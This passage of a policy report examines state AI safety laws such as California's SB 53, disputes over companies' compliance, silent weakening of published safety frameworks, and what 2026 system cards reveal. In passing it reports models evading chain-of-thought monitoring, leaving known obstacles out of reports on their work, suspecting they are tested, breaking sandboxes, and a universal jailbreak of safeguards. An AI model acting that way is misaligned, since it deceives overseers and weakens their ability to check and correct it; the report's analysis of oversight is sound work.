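### New York and Illinois

SB 53 has inspired similar laws elsewhere in the United States. The state and EU rules have much in common but differ in their definitions and in which companies they cover. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that such details can seem small but have often been serious obstacles to legislation.

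| Law | Start date | Main differences from SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours to report a safety incident instead of 15 days; a dedicated oversight office in the Department of Financial Services; up to $3 million for repeat violations |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Audits start in 2028 | An independent audit every year |

The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further than SB 53 and would have banned developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to amend it. The amended version drops the ban and follows SB 53 much more closely.

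Illinois will require large developers to undergo an independent audit every year. The other two laws leave outside review to the company, though California's requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public allegation that a company had violated SB 53 came less than six weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. Its system card, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, describes the release as the company's first launch treated as "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, but was taking precautions in case it had.

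The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, argued that a High rating obliged OpenAI to add safeguards against misalignment as well as misuse. Misalignment safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the group said OpenAI had apparently released the model without them. Nolan also says that OpenAI released the card with the model, so the dispute was about what OpenAI had done, not late publication.

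OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. In its view, a model needs the extra safeguards only when it combines High cybersecurity ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently over extended periods. OpenAI had concluded from indirect tests and the judgment of its own experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, that GPT-5.3-Codex did not have this autonomy. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify its intent in the system card.

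One weakness of this defence is that OpenAI published its interpretation with the model, when it could have amended the framework beforehand. Model Republic's critical account of the case, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, points out that OpenAI says in the card's introduction that it is activating the "associated safeguards", but concedes on page 29 that its measures may not appear to meet the framework's standard. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the documents' wording ambiguous at all.

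OpenAI's interpretation also depends on long-range autonomy, which it can't measure well. The company told Fortune that it had no definitive way to assess this ability and was relying on proxy measures while it developed better tests. The Midas Project noted that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. This makes it harder to accept, without seeing the tests, a confident claim that GPT-5.3-Codex had not crossed OpenAI's line. It doesn't prove that the model had crossed it, since a model can lead a benchmark and still be unable to work alone for long.

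If the case went to court, the ambiguity might help OpenAI less than it seems to expect. SB 53's good-faith defence covers misleading statements but not the separate duty to comply with the framework, so a company that sincerely misunderstood its own framework could still be liable for breaking it. OpenAI's better argument would be that its interpretation was correct, but a judge would then have to decide the meaning of a framework that OpenAI itself calls unclear.

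OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation. As of early December 2026, there was no public sign of an official finding, and the Attorney General does not appear to have brought an SB 53 case against any company.

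### The lawsuits of November 2026

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the July cyberattack on Hugging Face, under laws much older than SB 53. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control, even though it had failed to follow its own internal policies. SB 53 forbids similar conduct only if it concerns catastrophic risk or a company's published framework, limits that unfair competition law does not have.

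The older law also gives the state more remedies. The state is asking the court to order OpenAI to change its conduct and hand over any profits from the alleged misconduct, whereas SB 53 provides only for fines. The older law's fines are smaller. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If a court counted only the roughly 80 times OpenAI says it lost control of its agents during testing, the two named defendants would together owe about $400,000. The total could be much larger if the court also counted misleading statements, or each person who relied on them.

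OpenAI gave the figure of 80 to the Attorney General's office. The state says the company otherwise obstructed the investigation, answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI disputes this. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told CBS News that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem and would keep sharing information with the state (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). He also said the lawsuit singled out OpenAI for a challenge that every major AI company had identified. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

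Four days earlier, several advocacy groups had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) also relies on the older law. The groups could not sue for SB 53's penalties because only the Attorney General can. But private plaintiffs suing under unfair competition law generally have to show that they lost money or property.

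### "Trust but verify" and its critics

"Trust but verify", the idea that companies design their own precautions and the government checks them, comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the governor's working group published in June 2025. In their Carnegie report of November 2026, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues defend this approach as a way to avoid regulating too early or too late, and discuss how to carry it out. If a statute had prescribed particular safety tests in 2025, companies might already have to run obsolete ones. A company can replace an outdated test in its framework within weeks, while a legislature may need a year or more to change a statute.

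Several contributors have since joined organisations with a direct interest in the law. One now works for the Office of Emergency Services, another works for Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group works for OpenAI. The report credits them with work done in their previous jobs, and they were presumably hired for their expertise. But the case for trusting companies comes partly from people who now work at them.

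Critics object that SB 53 punishes companies for breaking their promises but not for making weak ones. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, describes the law's demands as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), preferred the original RAISE Act because its ban on unreasonably risky releases would have given the public some recourse against a company with a poor plan. New York dropped the ban, so this criticism applies to both states' laws.

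The law may even reward vagueness. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of a violation because the Preparedness Framework links a particular rating to particular safeguards. METR found in 2025 that xAI's framework listed measures that the company "may utilize", which would have made a similar accusation much harder. A cautious lawyer at any large developer would notice the difference and advise the company to promise less. Singer and colleagues treat how much detail a framework should contain as one of the main choices that California still has to make. It may be the most important one, since nobody can verify compliance with a promise with no definite content.

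Americans for Responsible Innovation also criticises SB 53 for being hard to update, and wants federal agencies to have the power to set binding standards. Under SB 53, the Department of Technology can recommend new definitions, but only the legislature can adopt them. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that an earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General make rules. Leaving updates to the legislature gives companies more certainty and voters more control. But if developers learn to train dangerous models with fewer than 10^26 operations, the law will not cover those models until legislators change it.

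Verification currently looks like the weakest part of the approach. SB 53 gives the state incident reports, summaries of internal risks and the power to fine companies for lying, and it protects certain employees who report dangers. It doesn't require anyone outside the company to test a model or read the full results. The Attorney General had to use subpoenas to seek more information about OpenAI's incidents, and he says he still didn't get the details he needed. If he is right, a determined company can keep most of the evidence to itself for months, even during a formal investigation.

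Singer and colleagues, who don't claim that SB 53 is sufficient, want California to build its capacity to evaluate models, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that automate AI research. Illinois's audits may provide some of the missing verification, but they don't start until 2028. A federal law could change the rules before then, because SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law overrides it. California's Attorney General has already opposed three federal attempts to block state regulation of AI, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026).

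## How companies change their published safety frameworks

SB 53 forbids large developers from violating their own safety frameworks, but they can rewrite those frameworks at any time. Suppose that in January the maker of Alder promises to have outside experts test every new model before release. In June it deletes that promise, and in July it releases a model that no outsider has tested. The release complies with the July version of the framework, and someone who reads only that version won't learn that the same release would have violated the framework in May.

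To notice a change to a framework, a reader needs both versions and a way to compare them. Some frameworks are more than forty pages long and companies often reorganise them, so most readers rely on the company's own account of what it changed.

### Four kinds of account

Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected 43 versions of the frameworks of the twelve companies that have published one, along with whatever each company said about its revisions. Seven of the companies had revised their framework under a new version label, nineteen times in all. They accounted for those revisions in four ways:

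- A redline is a marked-up copy that shows every deletion and insertion. Anthropic published one for five revisions, and no other company published any.
- An itemised list names individual changes. Companies published one for six revisions. OpenAI's had twelve numbered entries.
- A narrative describes the revision in prose, usually in a blog post. Companies did this for four revisions.
- For the remaining four revisions, all by xAI, there was no account at all.

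Companies also replaced nine files without changing the version label, so two people could have different documents with the same label. Most of these edits fixed minor errors such as typos. But in early 2025 Meta deleted the words "match or" from its description of the models its framework covered. This limited the framework to models that exceeded the best existing ones, whereas the Seoul commitments also cover models that match them.

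The Midas Project, which later accused OpenAI of violating SB 53, keeps a public log called AI Policy Watchtower of changes to AI companies' policy documents, including unannounced ones. The log does not measure how common these changes are.

### The silent revision rate

Zhu measures this with the silent revision rate, the share of material changes that a company's own account does not identify. The unit is a commitment, which is any statement that binds the company to a practice, from "must" down to "may". A change is material if it alters what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who has to act, how strongly it binds, what the company will disclose, or what follows from a test result. Rewording at the same strength doesn't count.

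Each material change then goes into one of three groups. It is announced if someone who read only the company's account would know that this commitment had changed and in which direction. It is partly announced if the account mentions the commitment, or the kind of commitment, but not how it changed. For example, Microsoft used to promise to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, and now promises to do so every twelve. In its change log, Microsoft mentions "adjusting the update cadence", but readers can't tell from this that the discussions became less frequent. A change is silent if the account doesn't refer to it at all.

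With M material changes, of which S are silent and P partly announced, there are two rates:

strict rate = (S + P) / M

lenient rate = S / M

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is a small example. Between versions 3.0 and 3.1, in April 2026, Anthropic left 56 commitments unchanged, weakened four and added one, so M is 5. The redline shows all five changes, so both rates are zero. Without the redline, readers would have only the note on Anthropic's website and the change log inside the policy. There, Anthropic mentions how it uses internal feedback on its risk reports, but not whether that commitment became stronger or weaker, so P is 1. It doesn't mention a change to the comparison used to decide whether a risk report must cover an unreleased model, so S is 1. The strict rate is then (1 + 1) / 5, or 40%, and the lenient rate is 1 / 5, or 20%.

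In its website note, Anthropic (2026) described two clarifications that it said did not significantly change the policy's substance, along with "smaller edits for style and clarity". A reader who trusted the note would have had little reason to open the redline. The redline doesn't mark whether a change weakens the policy, so readers have to work that out themselves.

### What the study found

Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions of companies' safety frameworks. Eight of the revisions came with an account of the changes other than a redline, and those eight contained 392 material changes. The accounts failed to disclose 64% of these changes under a strict standard and 30% under a lenient one. The difference, about a third of the changes, consists of cases where the account identified the right topic but did not state the change itself.

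| Revision | Account | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 (October 2024) | List | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 (April 2025) | List | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 (September 2025) | Narrative | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 edition (February 2026) | List | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 (February 2026) | Narrative | 86 | 67% | 31% |
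| Meta 1.1 to 2 (April 2026) | List | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 (April 2026) | List | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Naver 2024 edition to 2.0 (July 2026) | Narrative | 24 | 71% | 25% |

The other four revisions are xAI's. They contained 88 material changes, but xAI published no account of what it changed, so the averages exclude them. Counting all 88 as silent would raise the strict rate to 71%. The averages also exclude Anthropic's five redlined revisions, and including those would lower the strict rate.

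Longer accounts don't seem to identify a larger share of the changes. Anthropic wrote more than 14,000 words about version 3.0 and clearly identified 28 of 86 changes, while Google DeepMind identified 14 of 27 in 358 words. Lists missed a slightly smaller share of changes than narratives did (61% against 70% on the strict measure), but with only eight revisions the difference could easily be due to chance. Zhu thinks the number of separate items matters more than the format, because companies that listed more items tended to miss a smaller share of changes. The evidence for this is thin, since the correlation nearly disappears once the number of items is divided by the number of changes they had to cover.

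Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. These figures exclude 173 new commitments, many of them in Meta's 2026 revision. If every new commitment counts as a strengthening, the 230 make up a little under half of all changes. Zhu also counts a change as a weakening if it both strengthens and weakens a commitment. Excluding those changes lowers the 75% to 70%.

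On the strict measure, companies made 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings silently. On the lenient measure, the figures were 33% and 30%. So companies were about as likely to mention the topic of a weakened commitment as of a strengthened one, but less likely to say whether the commitment had become weaker or stronger. Zhu does not infer that they meant to hide anything. The people who write change logs may be more eager to describe the new measures they worked on.

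All these numbers depend on judgments about what an account conveys. A Claude model did the first round of coding, Zhu made the final judgments, and no other person coded anything. Claude models also did the reliability checks, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the companies in the study. The models agreed well on which changes were material but much less on whether a company had announced them. Two of them scored about 0.6 against Zhu's codes on whether changes were announced, below the usual minimum of 0.667 on a standard scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

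Most of the disagreement was about how much credit to give for a partial mention, which greatly affects the lenient rate. When Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. The strict rate is therefore much safer to quote, but it depends on counting individual commitments. If sections of the document are counted instead, and a section is treated as announced when the account identified any change in it, the strict rate is 49%.

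### Anthropic drops its pause pledge

Anthropic openly announced the best-known weakening of a framework. When it published version 3.0 of its RSP on 24 February 2026, it explained at length that it was giving up the policy's central promise. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that in the original version, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Version 2.2 still contained a promise to pause training if the company's security fell short of the required standard.

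In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, the company separates the safeguards it plans to adopt whatever its competitors do from more ambitious ones that it recommends for the whole industry. It writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving a model that could squeeze two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one:

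- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk. It will delay until its own precautions are as good as theirs.

Neither promise applies if a careless competitor is close behind, which is when a company would be most tempted to cut corners and when the old pledge would have mattered most.

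Anthropic had arguably begun to loosen the pledge sixteen months earlier. Version 1.0 committed it to pause if its safety procedures couldn't keep up. Under version 2.0 it would instead "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", and could use substitute safeguards that gave the same assurance. Zhu codes this as a silent weakening. In the change log for version 2.0, Anthropic said it was "maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards. Anthropic could reasonably reply that an equally good substitute is an adequate safeguard, but a reader of the change log would not have learned that Anthropic no longer promised to pause.

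Anthropic was also less open about the details of version 3.0 than about its main change. It was the only revision since May 2025 for which the company published no redline. Anthropic explained the revision at length but did not mention, for example, that it had dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

### Roadmaps and risk reports

In exchange for the pledge, Anthropic promised to publish more. It now keeps a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of dated goals for security, safeguards, policy and alignment. These are "not hard commitments", but Anthropic promises to publicly grade its progress. Every three to six months it also publishes a risk report covering all its released models and some unreleased ones. In the report, Anthropic must estimate the risk that remains after safeguards and explain why it thinks the benefits justify that risk. If it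 relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models are just as dangerous, the report must be approved by both its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the directors.

Anthropic has to get a report externally reviewed only if the report covers a model above the research-speed threshold described earlier and has significant redactions. Anthropic itself decides whether the model has reached the threshold, and its executives, board or the trust decide whether the redactions are significant. The reviewer sees the report with almost nothing removed and publishes an opinion, including on whether the redactions were fair. Since version 3.2, in April 2026, the trust has also been able to request a review, and it must approve the reviewer. This is an improvement because executives can no longer avoid a review by deciding that the policy doesn't require one.

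Anthropic's roadmap has been easy to follow so far. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) preserves the original wording and target date of each goal that the company has completed or substantially changed. In February, Anthropic set a goal of building, by January 2027, an internal method for finding jailbreaks that was at least as good as the combined efforts of participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. On 19 October, it announced that it had completed the goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run between April and September. Readers can check that the goal wasn't quietly lowered, but they can't tell from the archive whether the result is right, because Anthropic did the comparison itself.

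### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' answer

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those results weren't enough to show that the risk was high. Second, governments had moved slowly. Third, one company might not be able to meet the highest safety levels alone. The research organisation RAND had described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic argued that if it paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

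Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI as thezvi, thanked Anthropic for admitting in advance that it wouldn't keep its promises. But he argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people had relied on those promises, and that breaking them makes it harder for companies and governments to trust each other's promises. He complained in a second post that the new policy has almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models, because Anthropic promises to make a good argument for safety but decides for itself "what is a good argument."

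Anthropic raises a serious concern about pausing alone. A company that did so could lose its influence over the others without making the world any safer. But this was foreseeable in 2023. Anthropic writes that it recognised from the start that it would probably be unable to meet some of the later requirements by itself, and hoped governments would be helping by then. It would have been more honest to put that condition in the pledge. The company argues more convincingly that it could have kept the pledge in name by defining the higher safety levels so loosely that it could easily meet them. That would have been worse for outsiders, who would have had to discover the retreat for themselves.

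Anthropic did slow down later in the year. On 30 November, its chief executive announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models and moved the start of its next model's training from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It would also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for AI research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls the measures voluntary first steps that the company hopes "to formalize over time". Until it does, Anthropic can reverse the pause, and outsiders have no published condition to hold it to.

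### The compliance framework

The RSP is voluntary. Anthropic addresses laws such as SB 53 in separate documents, including its Frontier Compliance Framework, which is harder to check than the RSP. The framework had four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but only the latest was still online when Zhu collected the documents.

In the change log for the June version of its compliance framework, Anthropic says it revised a threshold for chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". The revision could have made the threshold easier or harder to reach. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic used almost the same words about the RSP, but it also published a redline, so readers could see what had changed. Readers can't check the compliance framework in this way, even though that document is more closely tied to the law.

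Some commitments have also moved between Anthropic's RSP and its compliance framework. Version 2.2 of the RSP described plans for independent checks of Anthropic's security, including tests by renowned experts. Version 3.0 omits these plans, and the compliance framework has a more general passage about regular independent reviews. Anthropic doesn't mention the move in its account of version 3.0.

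### Weaker pledges at other companies

Other companies had already made their promises depend on competitors. Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has let it adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a provision that lets it consider how much risk its model adds to what competitors' models already pose. OpenAI announced its change as item 11 of its list. Four other pledges also became weaker:

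| Company and date | Earlier pledge | Later version | What the company's account told readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Continue to give outside researchers and governments access for testing | Third-party evaluation at OpenAI's discretion | Nothing |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | A threshold for AI that speeds up AI progress, with doubling the 2020–2024 rate as an example | The same threshold, relative to "historical rates" and with no number | That it had "sharpened" its definitions |
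| Meta, April 2026 | Do not release a high-risk model | Deploy it if safeguards bring the risk down to moderate | The change, in plain words |
| xAI, June 2026 | Deploy a model only if it is dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK | Criteria for acceptable risk, with no number | Nothing, as xAI published no account |

Meta's change may matter the least, although it sounds the most dramatic. Staff already had to reduce a high-risk model's danger to a moderate level under the old text, and the new text requires strong evidence that the safeguards can withstand attacks. Google DeepMind's edit matters more than it seems, because without the example of a doubling, outsiders have much less basis for claiming that a model has crossed the threshold. OpenAI also added a footnote that its list omits. The footnote means that fine-tuned versions of a model below OpenAI's "High" threshold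 will ordinarily need no further safety measures. Bankston worried about a similar gap in Google's plan for one full report per model family.

### Should the law require a list of changes?

SB 53 requires a company to justify a material change to its framework within 30 days. Signatories of the EU Code must send the AI Office a change log explaining how and why they changed their frameworks. Zhu argues that a company can satisfy both rules with a general statement such as "we made our safeguard requirements more flexible", and proposes that the law also require a list of every material change and its direction. A redline would count as such a list, although Zhu concedes that it doesn't show direction.

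The strongest argument for the proposal is that it would take companies little work. A company already has both versions, and the people who edited a commitment know whether they made it stricter. The current duty also doesn't seem to have done much. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions before SB 53 took effect and 67% for the five after it, though eight revisions by different companies can't show what effect the law had. xAI's revision of June 2026 is a more direct test. Zhu counted 44 material changes in it and found no account of them. SB 53 required xAI to publish a justification if any of these changes was material in the legal sense, but the law doesn't define "material".

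That missing definition would also be a problem for the proposed list. Companies would decide which changes were material and whether they strengthened or weakened the framework, and even coders using the same written rules disagreed about some cases. A company could hide one important deletion among eighty trivial entries, or avoid the duty by writing a vaguer framework. A redline of a complete rewrite, such as version 3.0 of the RSP, would be mostly crossed-out text.

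Even an imperfect list would give outsiders something specific to dispute, so none of this justifies keeping the present rule. Lawmakers could make the list harder to abuse by also requiring a redline, which would let readers look for changes the company left out. They should also require companies to keep every earlier version of the framework online, because outsiders can't check the list without the old text.

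## What the system cards of 2026 contain and what outsiders can check

A company names its capability thresholds in its safety framework and reports in each system card whether a new model has reached them. By 2026, some cards ran to hundreds of pages. Outsiders can check some of the results by testing the released model, but the company's decision about whether a model has reached a threshold often depends on evidence that only the company has.

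### Length and coverage

*Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) collects 22 model and system cards. Together they contain about 476,000 words, which would take 33 hours to read at 240 words a minute. The system cards average 30,700 words, and Anthropic's are the longest.

According to unverified page counts that circulated in July 2026, the system card for Claude Fable 5 has 319 pages, the one for GPT-5.6 has 77 and the one for Gemini 3 has 26. It is also unclear which GPT-5.6 card was counted, because OpenAI published at least two versions. The preview version lists the "five most important things" to know about the models, and the full launch version lists six.

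A system card's length matters less to readers who know what to look for. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 has a contents list that runs to page 193, but the decisions about catastrophic-risk thresholds and the tests behind them take up only 23 pages. The longest part, at 43 pages, covers how well the model does at coding, mathematics and office work. A reader who cares only about biological weapons can skip nearly all of the card. The criticism that the cards are too long is stronger for journalists and lawmakers, who may not know which pages to read.

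Anthropic and OpenAI both published system cards for new flagship models in November 2026. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) covers Anthropic's. Mowshowitz goes through both cards section by section, Anthropic's in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* and OpenAI's in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

| | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic) | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol (OpenAI) |
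|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Below the threshold for novel weapons | High |
| Cyberattacks | Rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software flaws | Critical, the highest level |
| AI research | Below the threshold | Astra is High, Sol is below High |
| Alignment | Risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations is "low" | Similar to GPT-6 Astra on most tests |
| Outside testers | UK AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design | Include the UK AI Security Institute |
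| Safeguards | Fable blocks high-risk requests and a weaker model answers instead; Mythos is mainly for vetted organisations | Refusals, monitoring, defences against jailbreaks and against copying of the model |
| Internal use | Reviews of transcripts from in-house use | A section on the controls for in-house use |
| Adverse findings | Suspected more often than other recent Claude models that they were being tested | More likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work; Astra is better at evading monitoring in some tests |

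Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards, a practice that Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 also describes.

The table has no row for training data because the companies disclose so little about it. For Opus 5, Anthropic lists public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models as sources. It names its web crawler and gives May 2026 as the model's knowledge cutoff, but doesn't give the amount of data or the share of each type. Mowshowitz found no meaningful change to this part of the card for Mythos 5.2.

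Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI also document their models. *Model Cards*, a Free Systems website that condenses companies' cards into trading cards, includes Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 and xAI's Grok 4.6. Campsie and colleagues, who made the website, found that some companies report dozens of numerical tests and others only a handful. They call Grok 4.6 the first Grok model with any extensive documentation, although xAI had published cards for at least three earlier versions.

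### Why the cards are hard to compare

As the table above shows, OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as High for AI self-improvement, while Anthropic says that Mythos 5.2 is below its threshold for AI research. These ratings don't show which model is better at AI research, because the two companies set their thresholds in different places.

Test scores are also hard to compare. Campsie and colleagues point out that companies often choose different tests, and that when they choose the same one they may use different versions, tools or settings. The best models now all score near the maximum on many older tests. Companies replace these with harder tests, which distinguish between the best models for a while but prevent comparison with earlier models.

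Some of the companies' most important claims come from tests that nobody else can run. OpenAI reported that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The tasks came from OpenAI's internal use, so Google or Anthropic could not run their models on them for comparison.

Successive cards from one company are more informative. In September, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. In November, it disclosed that in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring. These findings don't compare Astra with Claude, but together they show that one of OpenAI's defences has been getting weaker. Mowshowitz concludes that this kind of monitoring has, or soon will have, little value where it matters most, though he admits that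 monitors with access to both the model's reasoning and its actions can still catch some sabotage attempts.

The AI Transparency Atlas, by Mamirov and colleagues, scores different companies' documents on one scale. Its checklist of eight sections and 23 subsections is based on the EU AI Act and the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Safety evaluation counts for 25% of the score and critical risks for 20%. AI agents collect the public documents for each model, and several language models then rate their completeness by consensus. Scoring 50 models cost less than $3, so anyone could afford to repeat it after every release.

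In the Atlas, xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic score about 80%, while most developers score below 60%. The biggest gaps across the 50 models concern deception by the model, false statements and child safety. xAI's high score is odd, since it got 14 out of 100 in the 2025 Transparency Index and a D for information sharing from the Future of Life Institute. This is probably partly because the Atlas gives less weight to training data and computing power, which xAI barely discloses. A company can also earn credit in the Atlas for covering a topic in a few sentences that give readers no evidence.

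### Bad news in the cards

Critics also say that companies choose which results to publish, and this is true of their advertising. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) said that the model had the best scores of any the company had tested on its automated behavioural audit, which runs a model through thousands of simulated scenarios. It also said that the model "still has limits" and directed readers to the system card.

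Anthropic's system card, published the same day, is less flattering. It reports that Opus 5.5, working as an agent without the extra safeguards that customers get, refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Opus 5.5 also did worse than Opus 5 in long conversations about surveillance and influence operations. OpenAI's documents show a similar contrast. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* opens with better slides, better spreadsheets and lower costs, but the system card reports that the model tends to leave out known obstacles, which any customer who relies on those spreadsheets should know.

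So the cards do contain unflattering results, though this doesn't show that they contain all of them. Anthropic says it may skip expensive studies, such as uplift trials, for a model that it considers no more capable than its best one. If it already has the safeguards that a threshold calls for, it may also discuss in less detail whether the model has crossed that threshold. Both policies save work on questions that would not change the decision, but they also mean that readers learn less about a danger once the company thinks it has dealt with it.

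A card can also be hard to interpret without the company's other documents. In July, Anthropic rated the overall alignment risk of Opus 5 "very low". In September, it wrote in the Opus 5.5 card that its assessment "remains" that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is "low". "Remains" is accurate if the comparison is with Anthropic's August risk report, which the card cites, but the rating had worsened since the July card. Readers have to read the risk report to learn why the rating changed.

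Companies also correct their cards after publication. Anthropic posted a new version of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 two days after the original, with a list of changes. The original had labeled several charts "Mythos" instead of "Fable" and misdescribed a result. These errors were minor, and listing them is good practice, but anyone who quotes a card should still note which version they used.

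### A card for a model that the public could not use

In April 2026, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which it withheld from general release. Under the 2023 White House commitments, Anthropic had promised reports only on public releases, so publishing this card went beyond its promise. The card let outsiders see why a company might hold a model back, which they rarely can when a company says nothing about an unreleased model.

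Most readers could not test anything in the Mythos Preview system card, because only organisations that Anthropic chose had access to the model. When a model is publicly available, a sceptical researcher can pay for access, repeat some of the experiments and publish any results that differ. Anthropic released a related model, Claude Fable 5, to the public in June, but testing Fable can't confirm what the earlier model did with different safeguards.

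OpenAI made the opposite choice that same April, releasing a version of GPT-5.5 to the public despite its cyber capabilities and relying on safeguards to block dangerous requests. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute judged GPT-5.5 the best model in the world at individual cyber tasks, and it appeared only slightly worse than Mythos at carrying out a whole cyberattack.

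The institute found a universal jailbreak for those safeguards after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed that the final version blocked all the serious jailbreaks they had verified. But the institute was unable to test that version properly, and Transformer described the situation as a private company "grading its own homework". A reader could therefore compare two companies' opposite decisions about similarly dangerous models and still not know whether OpenAI's model was safe.

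OpenAI also published less to support its decision. Mowshowitz, who had read Anthropic's cards for Mythos and Opus 4.7, called OpenAI's card "stingy" in *GPT 5.5*. A company that releases a dangerous model and relies on safeguards arguably owes readers more evidence than one that keeps the model to itself, because the public bears the risk if the safeguards fail.

### What makes a result checkable

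To check a result, an outsider first needs to know exactly which version of the model the company tested. For example, a jailbreak found in one version of GPT-5.5's safeguards might not work on the next. Unless Anthropic states otherwise, the results in its Opus 5 card come from the final version of the model with its safeguards on. Anthropic separately identifies tests of the "helpful-only" version, which has no safeguards.

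A model's score depends just as much on the prompts and tools used in the test. Free Systems' trading card for GPT-6 Astra lists a score of 99.9 on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether models can work out the rules of unfamiliar games. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores for Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* in September 2026. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard set-up, which the foundation uses to compare companies, and 99.9% with a set-up that included memory features designed by OpenAI. Both scores are correct, but someone who sees only the higher one will think Astra is much further ahead of its competitors than it is. A model's effort setting can also change its score. One of Anthropic's corrections to the Fable 5 card was that the model had done best on a business simulation with "high effort", not "max effort".

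A company should also state how many attempts the model had. Suppose that Alder, the invented model from earlier, gives a dangerous answer 3% of the time with its safeguards on, and that each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that someone gets at least one dangerous answer in n attempts is:

1 − 0.97ⁿ

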